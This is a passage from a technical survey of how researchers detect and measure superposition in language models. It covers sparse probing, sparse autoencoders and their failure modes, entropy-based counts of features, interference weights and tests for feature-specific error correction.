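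Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, went further and proposed that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and architectures:

L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time weighted by the learning rate, and ℓ is the number of layers. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m²ℓ. If a model has the best shape for its size, the formula implies that the width term is twice the depth term and that their sum is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of parameters. This exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.35 ± 0.02 that other researchers estimated for Chinchilla.

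Liu and Gore also fitted the formula to Pythia models, but they fixed the exponents in advance and estimated the width and depth terms from only six models. They concede that this evidence is less conclusive for width and depth than for training time. Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore co-wrote all four studies cited here in support of the 1/m law, including the one by Guo and colleagues, so the proposal still needs more tests by other groups.

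### Other explanations for the same curve

The loss can follow a power law without superposition. In many theories, a model learns features or skills in order of frequency, and the loss follows a power law because the frequencies do. Weak superposition in the toy model works this way. If tokens are the features, the frequency exponent α is about 1, and this explanation predicts a much slower improvement than researchers measured. But the frequencies of a model's abstract features are unknown. If α were 1.91 for those features, weak superposition would also give a loss exponent of 0.91. The case for strong superposition therefore depends heavily on treating tokens as features.

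Even an exponent of exactly 1 has other possible causes. Liu and colleagues mention a model in which many parameters perform the same task with independent errors, so averaging makes the loss fall as 1/m. They argue that this explanation applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

Godey and Artzi found another way that a narrow output layer can raise the loss. During training, the gradient passes from the token scores back to the final vector, which has far fewer dimensions. In the five model families they examined, this step removed 95–99% of the gradient's length.

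To isolate the effect of the output layer, they trained eight models with the same layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, varying only the output layer's rank, from 32 to 4,096. Higher ranks consistently lowered the loss. The highest-rank model matched the lowest-rank model's final loss with about one-sixteenth of the training data. The experiment shows that the output layer can affect the loss without a change in the middle layers' width. It can't by itself distinguish slower learning from a limit on which distributions the model can represent.

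Godey and Artzi trained models on an artificial language in which each text repeated a single symbol, so a model of width 576 could in principle predict it almost perfectly. With a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols, however, training failed at every learning rate they tried. This result helps distinguish the lost gradient from the limit on possible predictions. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and proposes a second prediction pathway to reduce both problems.

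Two other papers from 2026 extend the idea of superposition but don't test the proposed cause of the width law. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* relates loss to overlap in how a network responds to its inputs, and limits the 1/m result to cases where feature frequencies are sufficiently balanced. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* is about how quickly loss falls during training.

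Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements on token vectors support one interpretation of the output layer but don't identify what causes the loss to scale across the whole network. They propose testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. This test is harder in the middle layers, where no vocabulary lists the features.

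## Finding superposed features with probes and sparse dictionaries

Researchers have to find the features in a language model's middle layers before they can check whether the feature directions overlap. They mainly use probes and sparse dictionaries. To use a probe, they choose a property in advance and test whether they can read it from the activations. A sparse dictionary is a large set of directions that they train a second network to learn from the activations, and they then try to work out what each direction represents.

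### What would count as detection

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that researchers can make about a feature. For the feature "this text is French", they are:

1. **Representation.** Some decoder predicts from the activations whether a text is French, and does better than a guess made without them.
2. **Accessibility.** A decoder of a stated kind, such as a linear readout, estimates the feature's value to within a chosen tolerance.
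3. **Identification.** Researchers have recovered the feature direction itself.
4. **Functional substitution.** The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations.
5. **Causal deployment.** Changing the feature changes the output through the pathway that researchers claim.
6. **Mechanistic faithfulness.** The explanation correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to.

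A successful probe supports only the first two claims. Its weights form a readout vector, which can differ from the direction that the model adds when the feature is present. The probe may also detect a different property from the intended one. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes to tell false statements from true ones and needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. They suspect that the probe detected unexpected completions instead of falsehood. They also found neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, but switching off single neurons had very little effect on how well the model classified people. For similar reasons, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

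A single feature that meets all six standards is not evidence of superposition, because the two conditions for superposition, overlap and recoverability, apply to a set of features. To show that a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, researchers also have to recover more features than dimensions.

### Early evidence from sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 properties of text. They used linear classifiers as probes and limited each one to at most k MLP neurons. If a probe with k = 1 works well, one neuron is nearly enough to detect the property. The model may have spread the property across several neurons if the probe needs that many to detect it.

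The best evidence for superposition came from tests on 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Each test compared texts ending in the full phrase with texts containing only one of its two words in the same position. Many individual neurons separated the two kinds of text almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than to the original one.

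Adding up the activations of a few neurons removed most of this ambiguity. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security", and the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. For example, suppose each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. The sum is then 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else.

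Features for compound words are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Two of these features are therefore never active at the same position, which avoids the interference that causes errors in the toy models.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for two further signs of superposition. Single neurons predicted compound words better than random combinations of neurons did, so the neurons were not an arbitrary set of axes. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases. They expected this pattern from toy models, in which negative biases suppress interference. The weight pattern is indirect evidence, since training could produce it for other reasons.

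Other properties seemed to have neurons of their own, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model was active almost only on French text. Fixing it at zero raised the model's loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed its loss on other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 43 times as many neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. These experiments show that the models used the neurons, but they don't rule out that a neuron also responds to something too rare to appear in the sample.

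Gurnee and colleagues think it is evident that language models have more features than neurons. They argue, for example, that GPT-3 probably has information about more people than it has neurons (roughly five million). But they write that a conclusive demonstration would require identifying more features than neurons, which they did not do. Their 21 compound words are far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer of the one-billion-parameter model. A property that needs several neurons may also be a combination of simpler ones. If the model had one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", a probe for living female soccer players would need three neurons even without superposition.

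### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probing requires researchers to name each property and collect labelled examples, so they can't use it to list features they haven't thought of. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. For a layer of width m, researchers choose a number of latents n, usually much larger than m, and proceed as follows:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the layer's activation h at each token. The language model itself doesn't change.
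2. An encoder computes a value for each latent from its own weights eᵢ and bias bᵢ: aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ).
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions vᵢ plus a constant vector: ĥ = b₀ + Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.
4. Training adjusts all these weights to reduce the average of |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ|vᵢ|.

The decoder has the same form as the sum in the linear representation hypothesis. If training succeeds, aᵢ should estimate a feature's value and vᵢ its direction.

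The last term of the loss is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Suppose an activation is a vector of length 1. A single latent that points the same way can rebuild it with a penalty of λ. Two latents at right angles, each 45° away from it, need values of 0.71 each, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty is therefore lower for directions that can rebuild common activations with few latents. The factor |vᵢ| prevents the autoencoder from shrinking the penalty by combining tiny values with very long directions.

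The penalty also shrinks the latents' values. If a latent with a direction of length 1 represents a feature with true value t, and its activation is a, the loss is (t − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = t − λ/2. The activation is therefore too low by λ/2, and it is zero for features weaker than λ/2. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by using TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents for each input and sets the others to zero.

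This kind of encoder is a linear readout followed by a ReLU, so it is a weaker decoder than the sparse optimisation used in compressed sensing. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage because a sparse autoencoder resembles the language model's own MLP layers. They worried that a stronger method could recover features that the model itself can't access.

### The first large dictionaries

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with a single layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activations, and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They used case studies to argue that several latents had specific effects on the model's predictions and didn't correspond to single neurons. The effects were a useful check because the autoencoder had learned only from the activations, not from how they affected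 the output. The researchers took no position on whether the model was made up of such features or whether the features were a convenient description.

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures of it, although the autoencoders had learned only from text. When the researchers raised or lowered the values of some latents, the model's output changed in ways that matched their interpretation of those latents.

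Such interventions show that a direction influences the output, which no probe can show, but they don't establish that the direction is one of the model's own features. If a learned direction mixes "French" and "legal text", pushing the activation along it will still make the output more French. The reconstructions also explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which left up to 35% unexplained.

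### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuild activations, how easily people or other models can describe their latents, and how useful the latents are for detecting or changing a concept. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that scores well on these measures has necessarily recovered the right features.

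One experiment trained four types of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at once. Each autoencoder had the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while another type, which explained about 67% of the variance, came close to only 3 of the 3,200.

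Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the directions are right. But this was a difficult test. With 20 active features of value 1 in 100 dimensions, a linear reading has a typical error of √(20/100), or about 0.45, almost half the signal. The same formula gives 0.26 for 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, so the low recovery rates may not apply to language models.

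For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed random. Their main tests used autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the results for one type of autoencoder with about 160 active latents per token.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one latent | Editing a fact |
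|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept close to random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions, trained encoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder, trained directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on the detection test. The editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini describe latents and then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. Its predictions were 0.90 accurate for fully trained dictionaries and 0.88 for dictionaries whose directions were close to their random starting points.

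These small differences are a serious problem for the usual tests, but they don't show that training achieves nothing. Across two models and several layers, full training gave a statistically significant improvement in explained variance in all 30 comparisons, in concept detection in 21 and in editing in 20. In every version, part of the autoencoder could still learn. With fixed random directions, for instance, the encoder could learn when each latent should be active, which is what the detection test measures.

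The directions in the second row of the table were only partly random. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it could gain a component of up to 0.6 in a new direction. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02. These latents could therefore partly align with real features, but almost certainly none could closely match a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

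#### Patterns that need no learned features

Random directions can look meaningful. In the version with a fixed random encoder, each latent responded to an arbitrary direction in the activations, yet GPT-4o mini could predict the activity of about 30% of these latents with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Korznikov and colleagues also cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who obtained apparently interpretable latents from transformers with random weights. These transformers had learned nothing, so the patterns presumably come from repeated words and topics in the text, which still affect the activations.

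Looking only at the texts that activate a unit most strongly makes this problem worse. Bolukbasi and colleagues described this "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT in 2021. In a study by Gurnee and colleagues, one neuron responded to many different phrases in a sample of 300 million tokens. When they searched ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe". Those examples alone would suggest that the neuron has a single narrow meaning.

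### Latents that split, absorb one another or change

A broad latent in a small dictionary is often replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call splitting. If latents corresponded to a model's features, a larger dictionary should keep the old latents and add new ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models (2023)* describes one latent that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents respond to apostrophes in contexts such as "I'll" or "don't". It is hard to tell from the dictionary alone whether these are separate features of the model or pieces of a single one.

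In a related failure called absorption, a general latent does not activate on some inputs because a narrower latent also represents the general feature there. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "pet" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both features have the value 1 whenever a text mentions a dog. The penalty is 2λ if two latents represent them, but only √2λ, or about 1.41λ, if one combined "dog and pet" latent does. The "pet" latent then no longer needs to be active on texts about dogs, so it looks like a feature for pets with an unexplained exception.

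Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features when only their random starting weights differed. Treating any one autoencoder's dictionary as an inventory of what a model represents is therefore risky.

### Do larger dictionaries recover the same features?

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that this instability is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most k atoms and that a decoder can recover the atoms' values. They prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the dictionary of atoms is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly must use at least 2k directions on some inputs.

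Real dictionaries are approximate and probably too small, so the researchers also proved what they call the recovery principle. It states that a well-trained dictionary with n latents and suitable sparsity recovers every atom whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

pᵢ ≥ C · T(n)

where T(n) is the sum of the frequencies of all atoms rarer than the n-th most common one, and C is a constant. As n grows, T(n) shrinks and the guarantee covers more atoms. Small dictionaries should thus recover the most common atoms, and larger ones should keep those and add rarer ones.

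The guarantee covers few atoms in practice. If the frequency of atoms falls as 1/rank^1.5, the number covered is on the order of the cube root of n. For 131,072 latents, that is about 51 atoms, ignoring the constant factor. Dictionaries recovered many more atoms in simulations, but no proof explains why.

The researchers derived three predictions and tested them with TopK autoencoders, using nine dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents:

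- **Features should persist as dictionaries grow.** In dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
- **Dictionaries trained on different texts should share features.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across five sets of training data. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the share was at most 15% and usually near zero.
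- **Large enough dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.** Average recovery of features from three known hierarchies, such as places and species, was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

If the third prediction is right, larger dictionaries do more than produce narrower latents. As one case, the researchers traced the best latent for inputs with the prefix "a". The table shows the fraction of inputs that activated this latent for each of four longer prefixes.

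| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the middle-sized dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed much of the general latent's role. In the largest one, the general latent was again active on nearly all the inputs, alongside latents for the longer prefixes. The dip in the general latent's activity disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest one. Splitting may therefore result mainly from an overly strict sparsity limit and only partly from dictionary size.

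These results answer some of the objections about instability, but they don't directly concern next-token predictors. The two models tested, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, are embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The researchers suggest testing the residual stream next. They also didn't test whether the models use the directions. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, two supposedly matching directions can be about 45° apart.

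### Why the size of a dictionary is not a count of features

When a dictionary has more latents than the activation has dimensions, some of its directions must overlap. Its encoder also computes a value for every latent from the activation, whether or not the latent corresponds to a feature. Overlapping directions and recoverable values in a dictionary therefore don't show that the model's features meet the two conditions for superposition. To be evidence of a feature, a latent's value has to agree with something independent of the dictionary, such as a known property of the text.

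Latents found in one model can be checked against another model. Peng and colleagues compared their largest dictionaries for the two embedding models and found about 11,000 pairs of latents whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.7. This number is well above the models' widths of 3,072 and 4,096, which suggests that both models hold more readable properties than they have dimensions. The 4,096-latent dictionaries alone couldn't show this, because fewer than 3,000 of their directions persisted for either model. However, at a correlation of 0.7, a linear prediction of one latent from the other explains only about half the variance, which is far from accurate recovery. The shared latents could also be overlapping combinations of fewer underlying features.

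The earlier example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" shows how such combinations can inflate a count of features. Each of the four vectors combines gender with royalty and has a length of 1.41. An autoencoder can rebuild each vector with one latent per word, at a penalty of 1.41λ. If it instead had separate latents for "male", "female", "royal" and "not royal", each word would need two active latents, at a penalty of 2λ. Training therefore favours one latent per word, which gives four directions in two dimensions even though gender and royalty are not in superposition. Similarly, a dictionary could cover the circle formed by the days of the week with seven latents or with many more.

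Counting only the active latents doesn't solve the problem, because their number also grows with dictionary size. Dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents for the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million that were active in a test sample. The measured overlap changes with dictionary size too. Among the latents that Peng and colleagues selected for prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity between directions was 0.144 in a dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in one with 131,072. Part of the overlap in the smaller dictionary apparently came from latents that mixed the same general feature with different specific ones.

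## Measuring the amount of superposition and the interference it causes

The number of features per dimension in a single layer depends on which decoder is used to read the features, how much error is acceptable and which inputs the error is averaged over. Researchers also don't know what a language model's features are, so they rely on indirect measures. Some estimate how many features a layer holds, and others estimate how much the overlap between features affects the model.

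### Features per dimension

Shi and colleagues turn the two conditions for superposition into a number for layers whose feature directions are known. They choose a class of decoders, such as linear readouts, and a tolerance ε. They then take the largest set of features that meets both conditions, overlap and recoverability, and divide its size by the width:

features per dimension = (size of the largest set) / m

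A value above 1 means the layer holds more recoverable features than dimensions. A layer that stores all its features at right angles scores 0 instead of 1, because its features don't overlap.

The earlier example of two features in one dimension shows how much the count depends on these choices. At p = 0.05, a ReLU readout recovers each feature with an R² of 0.947, so the layer counts as holding two features per dimension at a tolerance of 0.06 but none at 0.05. When the features are rarer, at p = 0.01, R² rises to 0.99 and the layer holds two per dimension at either tolerance. With a linear readout, the count is zero at any tolerance below 1/2, however rare the features are.

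To measure superposition and interference in a language model, researchers would need a list of its features, their true values on each input and their directions. The number of latents in a sparse autoencoder is no substitute for this information.

### Counting effective features with entropy

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight each latent by how much the layer uses it. Their method has five steps:

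1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations.
2. Run it on many inputs and add up the size of each latent's activations.
3. Divide each latent's sum by the total for all latents. This gives a share sᵢ for each latent, and the shares add up to 1.
4. Compute the entropy H = −Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ and raise e to that power. The result, F = e^H, is the number of effective features.
5. Divide F by the number of neurons, meaning the coordinates of the layer.

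Suppose a layer has two neurons and three latents with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 1.04, so F is 2.83, or 1.41 effective features per neuron. With three equal shares, F would be 3. Unequal shares lower F because a latent with a small share adds little to the entropy.

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and they define superposition as having more effective features than neurons. A representation can meet this definition without meeting the one based on overlap and recoverability, and vice versa.

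The method can miss superposition when features are rare. Suppose a layer with two neurons has one common feature with a share of 0.9 and ten rare features with shares of 0.01 each. F is then only 1.74, or 0.87 per neuron, which counts as no superposition, even though the directions of eleven features can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. According to the toy models, rare features are the ones that should share dimensions, but entropy gives them the least weight.

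The method can also indicate superposition where there is none, because its formula uses how active the latents are but not their directions. In the earlier example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", a dictionary with one latent per word and equal shares gives four effective features in two dimensions.

#### Tests on toy networks

To validate the method, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks based on the design of Elhage and colleagues. Each network had 20 features and 5 neurons, and the sparsity varied from features that were almost always active to features that were almost always absent. The researchers calculated reference values for the amount of superposition from the networks' weights. They then trained an autoencoder with 40 latents on each network's activations and estimated the amount of superposition from the latents alone. The correlation between the estimates and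 the reference values was 0.94.

This is good evidence that the method can rank toy networks by how much superposition they have. It doesn't show that the counts are right, since a method that always doubled the true number would also correlate perfectly with it.

Dictionary size distorted the feature count in some settings. In a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple logic tasks, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept rising because the autoencoder split features into ever smaller pieces. A very strong penalty suppressed real features.

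#### Results on trained networks

The method found little superposition in tasks where theory predicts little. Bereska and colleagues reduced the width of small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences. The number of effective features per neuron rose towards 1 and then stopped, and the networks began to fail instead of packing more features into each dimension. This is probably because these tasks need most of their features on every input, so the features aren't sparse.

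Two other experiments gave less expected results. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half. The researchers suggest that the network stores each feature in several neurons so that the feature survives when some are switched off, which leaves less room for other features. They also tested the idea from *Toy Models of Superposition* that interference makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. If so, training a network to resist them should reduce superposition. In image classifiers, this training increased the number of effective features by up to 100% on two-class tasks, but reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks.

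They examined one language model, Pythia-70M, a small model with a width of 512. They used existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents for each attention block, each MLP block and the residual stream after each layer. The MLP blocks had the most effective features and the attention blocks had the fewest. The number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle ones and then rose again.

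The paper gives two different counts for the MLP block with the most effective features. The text says that about 21,000 latents were active and amounted to 5,600 effective features, or 11 per dimension of the block's output. A figure caption gives 10,000 effective features, or about 20 per dimension. Either count would mean a great deal of superposition if it could be taken literally.

But the size of the dictionary limits both figures. The number of effective features can't exceed the number of latents, so an autoencoder with 2,048 latents, four times the width, could not have given more than 4 effective features per dimension. The autoencoders for Pythia-70M had 64 times as many latents as dimensions, so values of 11 and 20 were possible. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the method only to compare networks analysed with identical settings. They also warn that it assumes features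 contribute independently, and that analysing single layers may miss features spread over several layers.

### Interference between latents

How much interference occurs depends on which features are active together, not only on the angles between their directions. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore combine the overlap of two latents with how the autoencoder uses them. If latents i and j have directions vᵢ and vⱼ of length 1 and values aᵢ and aⱼ, their effective interference is

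Iᵢⱼ = (vᵢ · vⱼ) E[aᵢaⱼ]

where E is the average over inputs. Two latents with an overlap of 0.3 that are never active together have an effective interference of zero. If two others overlap by only 0.05 but are both active on 10% of tokens, with an average product of 4 on those tokens, their effective interference is 0.05 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.02.

These terms affect the length of the reconstructed activation. If two latents with an overlap of 0.2 both have the value 1, the squared length of their sum is 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. The interaction term, 0.4, is 17% of the total.

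Costa and Tolooshams trained four types of autoencoder on the residual stream of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 latents, of which about 40 were active at a time. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary grew, but effective interference fell from its peak because training mainly separated latents that were often active together. Interference would have appeared to be getting worse if measured only by average cosine similarity.

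In autoencoders with separate encoder and decoder weights, the absolute values of the interactions added up to about 40–50% of the average squared length. Positive and negative interactions partly cancelled, leaving a net contribution of 15–25%. These percentages are large, but they describe how an autoencoder divides up an activation, and they change if the dictionary splits or merges features. A positive interaction makes the sum longer, which may or may not help the language model.

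### Interference weights

A more direct test is to measure whether interference makes a model's predictions worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with a width of 256 and 2.9 million parameters.

Researchers have studied virtual weights, which describe the direct effect of one component of the model on another through the residual stream. For example, the virtual weight from the token "IN" to the token "E" is the dot product of the embedding of "IN" and the unembedding vector of "E". It determines how much an "IN" directly raises the score of "E" as the next token.

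A vocabulary of 4,096 tokens gives about 16.8 million virtual weights from one token to another. But the embedding and unembedding matrices that produce them contain only 2.1 million numbers, so the model can't set every virtual weight separately. Increasing a useful one also changes others. The researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had already studied the problem in an artificial network.

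To include the MLP block, Turner and colleagues trained a 4,096-latent transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the block's output from its input. They then calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and output scores, including those that pass through attention. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

#### Effectiveness and helpfulness

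The researchers gave the virtual weights two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w that affects the score of token y directly, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² P(y)(1 − P(y))]

where s is the activation of the weight's source and P(y) is the probability the model gives to y. Suppose w is 2 and the source has the value 1 on one token in a thousand. If y then has a probability of 0.5, the effectiveness is 0.0005 nats. If y has a probability of 0.0001 because other parts of the model have ruled it out, the effectiveness is 2,500 times smaller. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect.

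A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the researchers remove it. Helpfulness is negative for a harmful weight, because removing the weight lowers the loss.

One of their examples is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model lower the score of "utions". When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, the weight to "E" came second.

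#### How many weights are irrelevant or harmful

The effectiveness of virtual weights varies smoothly over about ten orders of magnitude, so there is no sharp boundary between useful and irrelevant ones. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, and removing the least effective 85% raised it by 0.07 nats.

Turner and colleagues also estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% were helpful and 12.7% had no effect, which leaves about 40% harmful. Many estimates were too close to zero to determine their sign reliably, so the harmful share is very uncertain.

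Many of the weights in the sample were harmful, but the helpful effects added up to about 13 times as much as the harmful ones. The most effective weights were almost all helpful, and in each group the strongest helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Interference is thus widespread in this model, but training has kept it out of the most important connections.

The "utions" example is some of the best evidence of interference in a trained language model, because its source and target are both tokens, so the effect can't have come from an autoencoder's learned dictionary. The researchers argue that there would be no reason for the weight between them to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately. However, the model had seen only about 98 million tokens and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so some harmful weights might have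 disappeared with more training.

The result also concerns connections rather than the number of features. Like overlap in the unembedding, interference between tokens doesn't show that a model has more abstract features than dimensions. The researchers chose a tiny model because measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation, and they say that neither score scales well to the largest models. In the much larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many virtual weights whose source and target were never active together across millions of tokens. They suspected that these were interference weights but did not test whether the weights affected the loss.

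### Testing for error correction

A network that computes in superposition needs to remove interference before it builds up over many layers. Its later layers should therefore respond to changes along feature directions but suppress changes along other directions. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters.

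In their main experiment, the researchers took activations from an early layer of Gemma 2 9B and rotated each one towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then ran the rest of the model and measured how much the activation near the end had changed. Small rotations had little effect, a pattern earlier researchers had called an activation plateau. The researchers recorded the median angle, over 30 short pieces of text, at which the change passed a set threshold.

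Next, they compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. Let x₁ and x₂ be the sizes of the perturbation along the two directions, scaled so that either direction alone reaches the threshold at a size of 1. They fitted the points where mixtures reach the threshold to the curve

x₁^γ + x₂^γ = 1

If γ is 2, the curve is a circle, and a mixture has to be just as large as a perturbation along one direction. If γ is above 2, the model is less sensitive to mixtures, so an equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/γ) times as large. This factor is 1.12 for γ = 3 and approaches 1.41 as γ increases.

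A value of 2 corresponds to a quadratic response. In a layer of width m, such a response has at most m independent directions of sensitivity, so it can't single out more feature directions than the layer has dimensions.

#### The directions they compared

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of direction that might be features:

- Contrastive directions are differences between the average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers made 33 of them, for properties such as gender, wealth, natural language and programming language.
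- Dictionary directions came from the most active latents of an existing sparse autoencoder.
- MELBO directions came from a search for perturbations that change later activations as much as possible.

The three controls were random directions, directions from principal component analysis (PCA), and averaged differences between activations from unrelated texts. The third resembles the contrastive method but has no shared concept.

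The last column of the table follows from the average γ and gives the extra size that an equal mixture needs.

| Directions | Average γ | 95% confidence interval | Extra size for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Dictionary | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Differences between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
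| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The effect is small but consistent. For contrastive directions, the average γ stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 when the researchers changed the model, the layers, the source of the text or the way they measured the response. When they gradually rotated the directions towards random ones, γ fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

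The true effect might be larger, because the tested directions are only estimates of the model's features. In an artificial network that removes noise from its features and has 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, γ was 3 to 3.4 for the true feature directions and 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones. The lower range is close to the values in the language models, but the artificial network has only two layers and binary features, so the match means little.

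#### Other explanations

Plateaus might come from a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference. Alternatively, normal activations might lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the layer, and later layers might move activations that deviate slightly back onto it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge both possibilities but argue that the difference between candidate features and controls would still show that the model treats some directions specially.

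Special treatment doesn't require superposition. If a layer had fewer features than dimensions, stored them at right angles and applied a separate threshold to each, γ would still be above 2. The argument about quadratic responses would support superposition only if researchers found more than m such directions in one layer, but this experiment tested only a few dozen of each kind. A high γ also isn't enough to identify a feature, since in preliminary experiments a search for directions with the highest γ found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

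The experiment is therefore evidence for something that computation in superposition requires, which makes such computation more plausible in language models, but it doesn't measure how much of it they do.

### Whether any measure works for a whole model

The measures use different stand-ins for features, so their results can't be converted into one another.

| Measure | What it treats as a feature | Where researchers have applied it | What it cannot show |
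|---|---|---|---|
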